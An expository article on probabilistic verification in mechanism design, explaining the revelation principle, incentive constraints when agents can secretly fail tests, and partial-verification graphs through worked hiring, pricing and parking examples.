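# Probabilistic verification in mechanism design: using tests to discipline an agent's report

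## Private information and the limits of asking

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory about how to write rules for people who know things the rule-maker does not. A shopkeeper does not know what a customer would pay, and an employer does not know how able an applicant is. Either can ask, but the customer or applicant may gain by lying. Probabilistic verification adds a test, and the rule-maker bases her decision on both the answer and the test result. Honest people are more likely to pass than liars, but the test is sometimes wrong. The economists and theoretical computer scientists who have worked on this problem mostly want to know how much an unreliable test can achieve that asking alone cannot. That requires knowing what asking alone can achieve, which the older theory of mechanism design worked out in some detail.

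### The vocabulary

The rule-maker in these models is the principal ("she"), and the person with the information is the agent ("he"). The agent's type, written θ, is what he privately knows about himself, such as his income, his ability, or the most he would pay for a good. The principal cannot see θ, but she knows how common each type is. She controls a decision x, such as whether to hire or what to sell at what price. In the central paper on the subject, *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, Ball and Kattwinkel (2025) write u(x, θ) for the agent's payoff from the decision and v(x, θ) for the principal's.

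The decision may include a payment between the principal and the agent, called a transfer. Models with transfers usually assume quasilinear utility, so an agent of type θ who receives a quantity q of the good and pays t has utility θq − t. Types differ in how much they value the good, but they all value money equally. Other models rule out transfers.

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns the agent's messages, and any test results, into a decision. The principal commits to the rules before she hears from the agent and cannot change them afterward. If she could, she would raise the price when a customer admitted to a high valuation, so he would not admit it. A mechanism that uses messages but no test is a revelation-only mechanism.

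A social choice function assigns each type a decision or a lottery over decisions. For example, it might hire every able applicant and reject the rest. A mechanism implements the function if each type, doing what is best for himself under the rules, receives what the function assigns him. Many attractive social choice functions have no mechanism that implements them.

Two conditions matter most in what follows. A mechanism is incentive compatible if no type gains by misreporting or, where there is a test, by deliberately failing it. It satisfies the participation constraint if no type does worse by taking part than by staying away. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's economics prize, credits the economist Leonid Hurwicz with introducing incentive compatibility in 1972. Hurwicz also proved that no mechanism in a standard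 exchange economy can satisfy both conditions and be fully efficient.

### The revelation principle

So far, the principal can communicate with the agent in any way, such as by holding several rounds of talks, offering a menu, or inventing a code. Searching all these schemes for the best one would be hopeless without the revelation principle. Under this principle, any outcome that an agent's best play produces in some mechanism can also be produced by a direct mechanism, where the agent reports a type and does best by reporting the true one. Allan Gibbard formulated the first version in 1973, several economists extended it independently, and Roger Myerson gave it its most general form in papers between 1979 and 1986.

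The proof starts with any mechanism in which type θ does best by sending the message m(θ). Suppose the principal instead asks the agent for his type and, on hearing θ', does whatever she would have done on receiving m(θ'). Type θ could have sent m(θ') in the old mechanism but did best by sending m(θ), so he cannot gain by claiming to be θ' in the new one.

The argument assumes that type θ was free to send m(θ'). If m(θ') includes a document that θ does not have, his not sending it does not show that he preferred another message. A mechanism that lets him simply claim to be θ' may then give him an option he did not have before. For this reason, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) point out in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* that the usual revelation principle does not cover games with verification, and they prove a substitute for their own model.

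A smaller gap is that the revelation principle guarantees a truthful equilibrium but doesn't rule out others. Other equilibria can be a serious problem when many agents play against each other, but with a single agent the only question is which report he chooses when several are equally good for him.

When the principal has only reports to go on, the principle turns a vague question into a list of inequalities. A social choice function f is within her reach exactly when

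u(f(θ), θ) ≥ u(f(θ'), θ) for every pair of types θ and θ'.

Each type must like his own entry in the list at least as much as anybody else's.

### A job that everyone wants

An employer has one vacancy at a fixed salary. The applicants all want the job but differ in ability. They know how able they are, but she does not. The salary is the only payment.

Let p(θ) be the probability that type θ gets the job. Say he values having it at a(θ) and not having it at b(θ), with a(θ) larger than b(θ). He tells the truth only if

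p(θ)a(θ) + (1 − p(θ))b(θ) ≥ p(θ')a(θ) + (1 − p(θ'))b(θ).

Collecting terms gives (p(θ) − p(θ'))(a(θ) − b(θ)) ≥ 0. Since a(θ) − b(θ) is positive, p(θ) must be at least p(θ'). Type θ' faces the same inequality with the roles reversed, so p(θ') must also be at least p(θ), and the two are equal. Every type therefore gets the job with the same probability, however badly he wants it, because a(θ) and b(θ) have dropped out.

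Suppose that an able worker is worth 1 to the employer, an unable one loses her 1, and 60% of applicants are able. If she could see ability, she would hire only the able ones and earn an average of 0.6 per applicant. With only their reports to go on, she can do no better than hire everyone, which earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If only 40% were able, she would hire nobody and earn nothing.

Competition among applicants does not help the employer, because each applicant's chance of getting the job, averaged over what the others might report, still cannot depend on his own type. If she promised the job to whoever reported the highest type, every applicant would claim to be the highest possible type, as Ben-Porath and colleagues observe.

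Charging agents for a job or good can defeat the principal's purpose. For example, a government that wants a new hospital to serve the poor would undermine that aim by asking towns to pay toward it. Ben-Porath and colleagues also note that when an agent's willingness to pay is unrelated to his value to the principal, selling to the highest bidder is the same for her as drawing lots.

The result is this strict because there is only one job, so every applicant picks the message with the highest chance of getting it. Asking can help when the objects differ in quality. Pereyra and Silva (2023), in *Optimal assignment mechanisms with imperfect verification*, discuss earlier models in which a planner allocates both good and mediocre objects, such as public housing or college places. All agents rank the objects the same way, but some care more about quality than others. Those who care a lot will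 accept a bigger risk of ending up with something poor in return for a better chance at the best, so the planner can separate them from the rest by offering different lotteries.

### A buyer with a private valuation

Payments only partly solve the problem of private information. Suppose a seller has one item that costs her nothing, and a buyer values it at θ, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If the seller knew θ, she would charge θ and earn 1/2 on average.

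The seller does not know θ, so she might name a price p. The buyer accepts if θ is at least p, which happens with probability 1 − p, so her expected revenue is p(1 − p). This is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/4, half of what she would expect to earn if she knew θ.

The seller fails to capture the other quarter for two reasons. Buyers with values below 1/2 go without an item that costs nothing to supply, which loses 1/8 in value on average. Buyers with values above 1/2 pay less than the item is worth to them and keep the difference, which also averages 1/8. This difference is the information rent, the surplus an agent keeps because his type is private. For example, a buyer with θ = 0.8 pays 0.5 and keeps 0.3. The seller cannot capture that 0.3 by charging 0.8 to buyers who report 0.8, because this buyer would then report 0.5.

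The rent also explains why she turns away willing buyers. Cutting the price from 0.5 to 0.4 would bring in the tenth of buyers whose values lie between those prices, adding 0.04 to her expected revenue. But the half of buyers who already pay 0.5 would each save 0.1, which would reduce her expected revenue by 0.05. Overall, it would fall from 0.25 to 0.24.

A more elaborate scheme does not raise her revenue. Suppose she keeps the price of 1/2 and adds a lottery for buyers who value the item less, in which a payment of 1/8 buys an even chance of getting it. Buyers with values between 1/4 and 3/4 now choose the lottery, and only those above 3/4 still pay full price. She earns 1/8 from full-price sales and 1/16 from lottery tickets, for a total of 3/16, down from 1/4. The lottery attracts buyers between 1/4 and 1/2, who bought nothing before, but it loses money overall because buyers between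 1/2 and 3/4 switch to it from paying full price.

This holds for every possible menu, a result that goes back to Myerson's work on auctions in 1981. Pommey (2024), in *A Short Introduction to Mechanism Design*, derives it for any number of buyers. With one buyer and a uniform value it takes only a few lines. By the revelation principle, one need only look at direct mechanisms, in which type θ gets the item with probability q(θ) and pays t(θ) on average. His surplus is U(θ) = θq(θ) − t(θ). If he claimed to be θ' he would get θq(θ') − t(θ'), which is the same as U(θ') + (θ − θ')q(θ'). Truth-telling therefore requires

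U(θ) ≥ U(θ') + (θ − θ')q(θ').

Put θ just above θ', and the inequality gives a lower limit on how much the surplus rises between them. Swap the two and it gives an upper limit. As the types come together the limits meet, so the surplus must grow at the rate q(θ):

U(θ) = U(0) + ∫ q(s) ds, with s running from 0 to θ.

Selling to type s thus raises the surplus of every type above s, and a fraction 1 − s of buyers are above s. The seller's revenue is the value that trade creates minus the surplus that buyers keep, which comes to

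∫ θq(θ) dθ − ∫ (1 − θ)q(θ) dθ − U(0) = ∫ (2θ − 1)q(θ) dθ − U(0), with θ running from 0 to 1.

The buyer participates only if U(0) is not negative, so the seller sets it to zero. The factor 2θ − 1, called the virtual value of type θ, is negative below 1/2 and positive above. The seller therefore does best by never selling to the lower half of types and always selling to the upper half, which requires a fixed price of 1/2. Adding competing buyers does not change this threshold. In an example from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, bidders' values are uniform from 0 to 100, and the best reserve price is 50 regardless of the number of bidders.

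The derivation assumes a risk-neutral buyer, who values an even chance of something at half its worth. *Revenue Maximization with an Uncertainty-Averse Buyer* (2017) works through the same uniform example with a buyer who treats an even chance as if it were one in four. The seller adds a lottery in which the buyer gets the item half the time and pays 3/8 if he does. He buys outright whenever his value is at least 13/24, and her revenue is 25/96, slightly above the 1/4 from the posted price alone. So a posted price is not optimal for every kind of buyer, but this small gain comes from the buyer's dislike of risk rather than from any check on what he reports.

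### Checking the answer

In both cases, lying carries no penalty. In practice, people often check claims. Sellers who offer discounts to students or veterans send the buyer to an identity service such as ID.me or SheerID, which asks identifying questions or requests a document like a student card, then accepts or rejects the claim. Governments check reported incomes before they pay means-tested benefits, and insurers check claims. Ball and Kattwinkel motivate their work with these examples and note that none of the systems is perfect.

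Checks err in both directions. SheerID acknowledges in its marketing that checks sometimes reject legitimate documents because of poor images, and warns that scammers now forge documents with generative AI. According to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026), fraud and error led to overpayments of £9.9 billion in Great Britain in the financial year ending 2026, or 3.2% of benefit spending, while officials' mistakes led to underpayments of another 0.4%. For Universal Credit, which depends on income, Western (2026), a minister in the department, put overpayments at 8.5%, down from 14.7% in financial year 2022. These figures include honest mistakes as well as lies, so they don't measure how often false claims get through, but they make it hard to believe that any check is infallible.

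Economists have modelled checking under three different assumptions:

- Some types have a proof that others lack, such as a document that only a real student can produce. This is usually called hard evidence, and Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2026), in *Mechanism design for acquisition of/stochastic evidence*, extend it to agents who have to search for their evidence.
- The principal can discover the type for certain, but has to pay for the inspection. Ball and Kattwinkel note that "verification" in economics traditionally means this, and trace the approach to Robert Townsend's 1979 work on debt contracts.
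- The principal has tests that err, so that a liar sometimes passes and an honest agent may sometimes fail.

Even a fairly bad test of the last kind lets the employer do better than she could with reports alone. Suppose that able applicants pass it nine times in ten if they try, and unable ones three times in ten, and that she hires whoever passes. With 60% of applicants able, she now earns 0.6 × 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.42 per applicant, compared with 0.2 from reports alone and 0.6 if she knew everyone's ability. She did not need to ask anything, because she had only one test to give. With several tests, she can use the agent's report to choose which one to give. If he claims to be a veteran, for example, there is little point in asking for a student card.

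## The testing protocol and its incentive constraints

In Ball and Kattwinkel's model, the principal has a set T of pass-fail tests and chooses one based on the agent's report. A test could be a list of questions, a request for a pay stub, or a medical exam. The model represents each test τ only by its pass probability π(τ|θ), the chance that type θ passes if he tries. The principal and the agent both know these probabilities, but only the agent knows his type.

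### The five steps

The principal commits to her rules, and then:

1. The agent reports a type.
2. The principal picks one test. Her choice can depend on the report, and she can pick at random, with odds that she fixed in advance.
3. The agent sees which test he faces and privately decides whether to try.
4. If he tries, he passes with probability π(τ|θ), where θ is his true type. If he doesn't try, he fails for certain.
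5. The principal sees whether he passed, but not whether he tried, and makes the decision that her rules prescribe for that report, test and result.

Effort is no burden to the agent, so he fails a test on purpose only when failing gets him an outcome he prefers. Deb and Stewart (2018), in *Optimal adaptive testing*, make the same assumption about a worker whose employer gives him a series of tasks, so that they can study what the employer can learn without also studying how she motivates him to work.

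An agent can also randomize between trying and not trying. If he tries with probability 1/2, he passes with probability π(τ|θ)/2. By choosing how often to try, he can lower his chance of passing to any level between π(τ|θ) and zero, but he cannot raise it above π(τ|θ), and most of what follows depends on this asymmetry.

Limiting the principal to one test is less restrictive than it seems, because two tests can be treated as one compound test with more than two possible results. Ball and Kattwinkel extend the model to such tests by ranking the possible scores and letting the agent lower his score but not raise it. For example, a pupil capable of 80 marks could deliberately score 50 but not 95.

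### The incentive constraint

Let t(τ|θ') be the probability that the principal gives test τ after hearing the report θ'. Let g(θ', τ, pass) and g(θ', τ, fail) be the decisions that follow, either of which may be a lottery. An agent whose true type is θ, who has reported θ' and now faces test τ, can expect one of two payoffs:

Try(θ', τ | θ) = π(τ|θ) u(g(θ', τ, pass), θ) + (1 − π(τ|θ)) u(g(θ', τ, fail), θ)

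Fail(θ', τ | θ) = u(g(θ', τ, fail), θ)

The mechanism is incentive compatible if, for every true type θ and every report θ',

Σ t(τ|θ) Try(θ, τ | θ) ≥ Σ t(τ|θ') max{Try(θ', τ | θ), Fail(θ', τ | θ)},

where both sums run over the tests in T.

The left side is what type θ gets if he reports truthfully and tries on whatever test he faces. The right side is the most he can get by reporting θ'. His report determines the probability of each test, so t depends on θ'. His true type determines how often he passes and how much he likes the outcome, so π and u depend on θ. The maximum is inside the sum because he sees the test before deciding whether to try, so a liar can try on one test and fail another on purpose. The constraint omits partial effort because its payoff lies between the payoffs from trying and failing on purpose.

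The inequality must also hold when θ' equals θ, so that an honest agent never gains by failing his own test on purpose.

The payoff from trying can also be written as

Try(θ', τ | θ) = u(g(θ', τ, fail), θ) + π(τ|θ) [u(g(θ', τ, pass), θ) − u(g(θ', τ, fail), θ)].

An agent who lies can always get the decision that follows a fail, so the test only affects his chance of getting the additional benefit of a pass. The principal can therefore make a lie less attractive by choosing a test the agent is less likely to pass after telling it, or by changing the decision that follows a pass or a fail.

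Suppose a company sells software for 100, or for 40 to students, who have to upload a student card. A customer who isn't a student values the software at 130, and a forged card would pass the check one time in five. If he is honest, he pays full price and keeps a surplus of 30. If he claims to be a student and the company refuses to sell to anyone who fails the check, he has a 0.2 chance of a surplus of 90 and otherwise gets nothing. Lying gives him an expected surplus of 18, so he tells the truth. But if the company uses the same check and lets people who fail it buy at full price, lying gives him an expected surplus of 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 30 = 42, so he lies. However, refusing to sell also turns away real students who fail the check.

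Ball and Kattwinkel point out that in their model the agent's loss from lying depends on both the test and the principal's decision after a failed test. In an older group of models, a false report lowers the agent's payoff by a fixed amount, whatever the principal does.

### The revelation principle with tests

The principal could use a more elaborate protocol than these five steps. She could ask the agent for something other than his type, or send him a message after choosing a test and before he takes it, perhaps advising him not to try. Ball and Kattwinkel prove that if she can implement a social choice function with any such scheme, she can also implement it by asking the agent for his type and giving him a test, with the agent reporting truthfully and trying on the test.

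The first part of the proof follows an argument that Roger Myerson published in 1982. As in the proof without tests, the agent reports θ and the principal works out the message m(θ) he would have sent under the original mechanism. She then picks a test by that mechanism's rules and advises him to try or not to try, whichever he would have done. If he would have chosen his message at random, she draws it for him from the same distribution.

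The agent has no reason to lie or to ignore the advice, because claiming to be θ' gives him the same tests, and the same choice of whether to try on each, as sending m(θ') did under the old rules.

Documents cause no trouble for this argument, because in Ball and Kattwinkel's model every type can send every message, and the principal asks for documents by means of a test. Someone without the document can still make the claim. He will just be less likely to pass. (In Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont's model of 1986, by contrast, some types cannot make some reports at all, and there the revelation principle can fail.)

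After this first part of the proof, the principal may still advise some agents not to try. In the second part, whenever she would have given that advice, she instead asks the agent to try and treats a pass as a fail. A 2024 draft of the paper describes this as a mechanism that will "skip on the agent's behalf". The agent gets the decision that follows a fail whether or not he tries, so he is willing to try, and his outcome is the same as before.

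An example from Deb and Stewart illustrates the change. A firm has two equally common types of employee. One is suited to sales and wants to work there, and the other is suited to research and wants to work there. Both types succeed at a certain task 90% of the time if they try. The firm sends those who succeed to sales and those who fail to research. The research type then fails on purpose and always ends up in research, while the sales type tries and gets into sales 90% of the time. In the converted scheme, each employee reports his type, everyone tries to succeed, and anyone who reported the research type goes to research even if he succeeds. Each type has the same chance of each department as before. The converted scheme also makes it obvious that the firm doesn't need the task. Both types want what the firm wants, so they would tell it the truth if it asked, and it could then place every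 sales type correctly.

The same method works if an agent originally tried only some of the time. Suppose type θ' passes a test with probability 0.8 when he tries, and he originally tried half the time, so he passed with probability 0.4. Now he always tries, but the principal counts his passes only half the time, so he still gets credit for a pass with probability 0.4.

The change creates no new way to gain by lying. Suppose the principal counts a pass as a pass with probability e after the report θ'. If type θ reports θ' and tries with probability a, his result counts as a pass with probability a × e × π(τ|θ). Under the old rules, he could have achieved the same probability by trying with probability a × e. Every deviation from the new scheme therefore matches one from the old scheme, which did not benefit the agent. This argument assumes that every type can fail every test. Under the new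 rules, an agent who claims to be θ' may be certain to get the decision that follows a fail. If his type had been unable to fail under the old rules, this would be a new option, and he might prefer it.

The principal now always advises the agent to try, so her advice gives him no information and she can drop it. In Ball and Kattwinkel's result, the truthful scheme can reproduce both the decision each type gets and the probability that he takes each test, so a principal who preferred to use some tests less often would lose nothing by using it.

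### Which lies a test can deter

Suppose there is one good that everybody wants, and one test. Type θ1 always passes if he tries, and type θ2 always fails. The principal can reserve the good for θ1 by giving it to whoever passes. Ball and Kattwinkel show that she cannot reserve it for θ2, because if she gave it to whoever failed, θ1 would fail on purpose. The result would reveal the type of any agent who tried, but only θ1 can imitate the other type. They cite Myerson's example of playing the piano, where a good pianist can play badly but a bad one can't play well.

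The general rule follows from the agent's ability to lower his chance of passing. Suppose the principal gives test τ to anyone who reports θ', and type θ is tempted to make that report. If θ passes at least as often as θ', he can claim to be θ' and try with probability π(τ|θ')/π(τ|θ). He then passes with probability

[π(τ|θ')/π(τ|θ)] × π(τ|θ) = π(τ|θ'),

which is exactly how often an honest θ' passes. He therefore faces the same lottery over decisions as an honest θ'. To keep him from lying, the principal has to satisfy u(f(θ), θ) ≥ u(f(θ'), θ), the same inequality as when she had no test.

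A test deters a lie only if the type tempted to tell it passes less often than the type he imitates. If the principal picks among several tests at random, this must be true of at least one of them. A lower chance of passing may still not deter the lie, since even a small chance of a very good outcome can make lying worthwhile.

For a single job that everyone wants, the size of the effect is easy to work out. Say that an applicant who reports θ' gets the job with probability w1 if he passes and w0 if he fails, with w1 at least as large as w0. An honest θ' gets it with probability w0 + π(τ|θ')(w1 − w0). Type θ, pretending to be θ', gets it with probability w0 + π(τ|θ)(w1 − w0). The liar is therefore worse off than the person he imitates by

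(π(τ|θ') − π(τ|θ))(w1 − w0).

The employer wants this gap to be large, so she has to be strict with applicants who fail. Take the earlier test, which able applicants pass with probability 0.9 and unable ones with probability 0.3. If she rejects everyone who fails, these are also their chances of getting the job. Suppose instead that she feels sorry for the able applicants who fail, and hires half of everyone who fails. The able then get the job with probability 0.95, but the unable get it with probability 0.65. With 60% of applicants able, her payoff per applicant falls from 0.42 to 0.31.

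Since the agent can always fail on purpose, the principal needs tests that the people she wants to help are better at passing. With disability benefits, for example, a weak performance on a strength test is poor evidence of an injury because a healthy claimant can perform weakly too. An X-ray that shows a fracture is better evidence because a healthy claimant can't produce one. In the model, the injured claimant "passes" the X-ray by showing a fracture.

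This can make a statistically better test worse in practice. In Deb and Stewart's example, 30% of workers are of one suitable type, 20% are of another, and the other half are of a single unsuitable type. The employer gains 1 from promoting a suitable worker and loses 1 from promoting an unsuitable one. She can set one of two tasks, q or r.

| Type | Share of workers | Succeeds at q | Succeeds at r |
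|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable, first type | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Suitable, second type | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Unsuitable | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Task q is more informative than r because anyone who knew how a worker who tried did on q could simulate a result for r by tossing suitably weighted coins. If all workers tried, the employer would do best to set q and promote those who failed, earning 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.01 per worker. But workers would then fail on purpose, so she would promote everyone and earn nothing. Promoting those who succeed at q makes everyone try, but she loses 0.01 per worker. Her best option with a single task is to set r and promote those who succeed, which earns her 0.3 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.005. Deb and Stewart conclude that when effort is hidden, an employer can learn from a task only if she rewards success.

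### If the agent cannot secretly fail

Ball and Kattwinkel compare their model with two alternatives that give the agent less control. Under observable skipping, the agent can refuse a test but cannot fail it on purpose, and the principal sees the refusal, as when a driver refuses a breath test. With exogenous scores, the agent has no influence on the result. For example, a loan applicant usually can't affect what a lender finds in his credit history on the day of the check.

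The principal can implement the least when the agent can fail a test on purpose without her knowing. Anything she can implement in that case, she can also implement when skipping is observable, because she can treat a refusal as a fail. Anything she can implement when skipping is observable, she can also implement with exogenous scores. The revelation principle still holds with skipping in place of failing, so she can use a scheme in which nobody skips, and that scheme still works when the option to skip is removed.

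An employer can gain a lot from being able to tell a skipped test from a failed one. In the example with θ1 and θ2, an employer who can see refusals can reserve the good for θ2 by giving it only to someone who takes the test and fails. Type θ1 can't fail on purpose, and he gets nothing if he refuses the test. In Deb and Stewart's example, the employer could refuse to promote anyone who skipped task q, promote those who failed it, and earn the full 0.01.

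Exogenous scores would add nothing in either example, because the principal can punish skipping with a decision that every type dislikes. Ball and Kattwinkel note that whenever all types agree on the worst decision, observable skipping is as good for her as exogenous scores. If they disagree, it may not be. For example, a ministry might want to post northern officials south and southern officials north to keep them from favouring their friends, though every official would rather stay at home. It can do this if it can look up birthplaces itself. But if officials can openly refuse to let it look, it still has to post those who refuse somewhere. If it sends them north, the northerners refuse; if it sends them south, the southerners do; and if it tosses a coin, both do. The problem would go away if the ministry could dismiss anyone who refused.

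Ball and Kattwinkel argue that hidden failure is the natural assumption for the cases they study. Nobody can tell whether an applicant who leaves a question blank knew the answer, or whether one who doesn't produce a document has it. The assumption is also cautious, because rules designed for agents who can fail in secret still work if it turns out that they can't. Wrongly assuming that agents can't do this is a more serious mistake, since an employer who promotes people for failing task q would also promote those who failed it on purpose.

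### Why ask before testing

When an employer has several tests to choose from, the report can become valuable to her even though the applicant is free to lie.

Suppose there are three equally common types of applicant. Types A and B are suitable but have different skills, and type C is unsuitable. The employer has two tests and can give each applicant one of them.

| Type | Value if hired | Passes test a | Passes test b |
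|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | +1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| C | −1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Hiring everyone earns (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 1/3 per applicant. Reports alone cannot improve on this, because all three types want the job and so must all get it with the same probability.

Tests alone don't help the employer either. If she gives everyone test a and hires whoever passes, she earns (0.9 + 0.2 − 0.3)/3, or about 0.27, which is worse than not testing. Most B types fail the test, as do most C types. Among those who fail, suitable applicants outnumber unsuitable ones by 0.1 + 0.8 to 0.7, so she would do better to hire them too, which makes the test pointless. Test b has the same problem, and so does picking between the two at random.

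The employer now asks the applicant for his type before testing him. An applicant who reports A takes test a, one who reports B takes test b, and she hires anyone who passes. Type A gets the job with probability 0.9 if he reports honestly and 0.2 if he claims to be B, so he reports honestly. Type B does too, for the same reason. Type C gets the job with probability 0.3 whether he reports A or B. The employer's expected payoff is (0.9 + 0.9 − 0.3)/3 = 0.5.

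Asking and testing together raise her payoff by half, though neither helped her alone. This closes half the gap to the 2/3 she would earn if she could see everyone's type. Also hiring a fraction w of those who fail would lower her payoff, because types A and B would each gain only 0.1w while type C would gain 0.7w.

Asking for a report can help the employer more than adding a second test. Suppose she gave every applicant both tests, with independent results, but did not ask for a report. Her best rule would be to hire anyone who passes at least one test. Types A and B would each get the job with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92, but type C, with two chances to pass, would get it with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51. She would earn about 0.44, which is less than she earns with a report and one test.

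In the fully truthful version of this scheme, C must be willing to report that he is C. The employer must therefore hire him with probability 0.3, since he can get that much by claiming to be A. She must also reject a tenth of the A types, even though she knows from their truthful reports that they are suitable. She learns nothing from an honest applicant's test result. She uses the test to deter lying, which requires her to follow her hiring rules even when she would prefer not to.

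A real employer can instead tell applicants to choose their own test and hire those who pass. The C types then choose either test, and if they split evenly, six in seven of those who pass are suitable, compared with two in nine of those who fail. The employer already wants to hire those who pass and reject those who fail, so she has no reason to break her word. Each type has the same chance of being hired as in the truthful version, but the theory uses the truthful version because it is easier to analyse.

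Deb and Stewart's tasks q and r work in a similar way. If the employer lets each worker choose his task and promotes those who succeed, the first suitable type chooses q and the second chooses r, and each succeeds half the time. The unsuitable type succeeds with probability 0.4 at either task. The employer earns 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.05, ten times the 0.005 she earned from her best single task.

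Asking candidates to report their type helps only if more than one type is suitable. Deb and Stewart prove that an employer who only wants to promote suitable workers, all of whom want promotion, never needs to offer more tests than there are suitable types. If the employer removes the tests that no suitable type chooses from a menu, the suitable types do as well as before, while the unsuitable types have fewer tests to choose from and can do no better. If A were the only suitable type in the hiring example, the employer could give everyone test a and would gain nothing by asking.

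## Deterministic verification and the choice of test

Choosing the right test would be difficult even if tests made no mistakes. Under deterministic verification, each type either always passes a given test or always fails it. Economists studied this case first, usually calling it partial verification, and found that the revelation principle seemed to fail. This apparent failure had to do with how tests were paired with reports.

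### Who can claim to be whom

Green and Laffont's *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (1986) began this literature with a model that contains no explicit tests. An agent of type θ can make only the reports in a set M(θ), which always includes the truth. The principal bases her decision on the report. These sets define a directed graph, with an arrow from θ to θ' if type θ can claim to be θ'. Without verification, arrows connect every pair of types in both directions.

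Strausz (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*, retells their example with three types, which can be illustrated by a firm that employs juniors, intermediates and seniors. A junior can pass as an intermediate and an intermediate can pass as a senior, but a junior can't pass as a senior. Nobody can understate his grade. Everyone wants a parking space, but the firm wants to give spaces only to intermediates and seniors.

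If the firm wants truthful reports, it has to give a space to anyone who reports "intermediate", and juniors will then report that too. The firm can instead exclude just the juniors by giving spaces only to those who report "senior". Seniors will do so truthfully and intermediates will lie, but juniors cannot get away with so big a lie.

The usual proof of the revelation principle would have the firm ask for the truth and treat a report of "intermediate" as if it were "senior", because intermediates would otherwise claim to be senior. Juniors, who can claim to be intermediate but not senior, could then be treated as senior by lying.

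Green and Laffont identified the graphs on which this problem never arises. Their nested range condition requires that if θ1 can claim to be θ2, and θ2 can claim to be θ3, then θ1 can also claim to be θ3:

θ2 ∈ M(θ1) and θ3 ∈ M(θ2) together imply θ3 ∈ M(θ1).

To see why this condition is enough, let r(θ) be the report, truthful or not, that type θ makes under some mechanism. The principal switches to a new mechanism that assigns to each report θ' the decision the old one assigned to r(θ'). If type θ can claim to be θ', then the condition implies that he could have reported r(θ') under the old mechanism, because θ' could. Since he chose r(θ), and telling the truth now gets him the same decision, he doesn't gain by claiming to be θ'.

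The condition is also necessary. If it fails for some θ1, θ2 and θ3, the principal can offer whoever reports θ3 a good that everyone wants. Type θ2 gets it but θ1 doesn't. No truthful mechanism can do the same, because θ1 would claim to be θ2.

The condition holds when agents can hide any amount of what they have but can't invent more. Someone with $20 can show $10 or $5, and someone with $10 can also show $5. The condition tends to fail when small lies are possible and large ones are not, because several small lies add up to a large one. Singh and Wittman (2001), in *Implementation with partial verification*, suspected that it was too restrictive for many economic settings, so they studied mechanisms in which agents need not report truthfully. They also showed that verification combined with transfers can sometimes allow efficient trade between a buyer and a seller when it would otherwise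 be impossible.

### What honesty costs

Payments can make a truthful mechanism work where it would otherwise fail, though they may be expensive. Suppose a parking space is worth $100 to every employee. The firm could pay $100 to anyone who reports "junior", so juniors would have no reason to exaggerate. The scheme in which intermediates lie, by contrast, costs the firm nothing. *Mechanism Design* (Caragiannis, Elkind and colleagues, 2012) uses an equivalent example and shows that paying juniors is the cheapest truthful scheme that leaves nobody worse off for taking part.

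Payments can remove the incentive to lie in some mechanisms, so the revelation principle holds on more graphs when the principal can use payments. The parking graph is one of these additional graphs, because employees can only overstate their grade and the firm can always pay the lower grades enough to keep them honest.

Yu (2011), in *Mechanism design with partial verification and revelation principle*, showed that the first characterisation of all such graphs, by Vincenzo Auletta and his co-authors, was wrong, and supplied a correct one. Auletta, Penna and colleagues (2011), in *A response to “Mechanism Design with Partial Verification and Revelation Principle”*, accepted the correction and described the right condition, strong decomposability, as slightly weaker than their own. They added that with payments even the nested range condition does not guarantee the revelation principle. Taken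 literally, that can't be right, because the proof above still works when each decision includes a payment. With payments, however, the nested range condition is no longer necessary.

If lies can save the principal money, she might stop requiring truthful reports, but she then has to work out which types should lie and what they should say. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that finding the cheapest mechanism of this kind is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a fast method that works in every case. The problem remains NP-hard even with only two possible decisions, no cycles in the graph, and at most two false reports open to each type. The cheapest truthful mechanism, if one exists, is easy to compute.

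### The test behind each report

Ball and Kattwinkel attribute the apparent failure of the revelation principle to Green and Laffont's setup. To "pass as" a senior, an employee must pass some test, such as answering a senior's questions or producing a senior's badge. Drawing the graph therefore assigns one test to each report before the principal has decided what she wants to achieve, and that test may be wrong for her goal.

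In the parking example, the firm can ask each employee's grade and give the senior test to anyone who reports "intermediate". Intermediates can pass it, so they report honestly and get their spaces, while a junior who claims to be an intermediate fails the test.

Sometimes no single pairing of reports and tests works for every goal. Ball and Kattwinkel adapt an example from Green and Laffont in which θ1 can pass as θ2, θ2 as θ3, and θ3 as θ1. Each type can also pass as itself. If τi is the test for passing as θi, each test excludes exactly one type.

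| Test | θ1 | θ2 | θ3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ1 | passes | fails | passes |
| τ2 | passes | passes | fails |
| τ3 | fails | passes | passes |

Suppose all three types want a good. To give it to θ1 and θ2 but not θ3, the principal has to use τ2, the only test that θ3 fails. To give it to θ2 and θ3 but not θ1, she has to use τ3. So the right test for θ2 depends on which type she wants to exclude.

The principal may even need two tests for the same report. Suppose the good comes in a high-quality version, worth 10 to every type, and a low-quality version, worth 6. The principal wants to give the high-quality version to θ1 and the low-quality one to θ2 and θ3. If she gives τ1 to everyone who claims to be θ1, θ3 can lie and pass, and if she gives them τ2 instead, θ2 can. Either way, one type can get the high-quality version by lying.

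Ball and Kattwinkel's solution is to choose the test at random. An agent who reports θ1 takes τ1 or τ2 with equal probability, and gets the high-quality good if he passes and nothing if he fails. An honest θ1 passes both tests, so he always gets the good. Each of the other two types passes only one of the tests, so reporting θ1 would give them 5 on average, less than the 6 they get by telling the truth.

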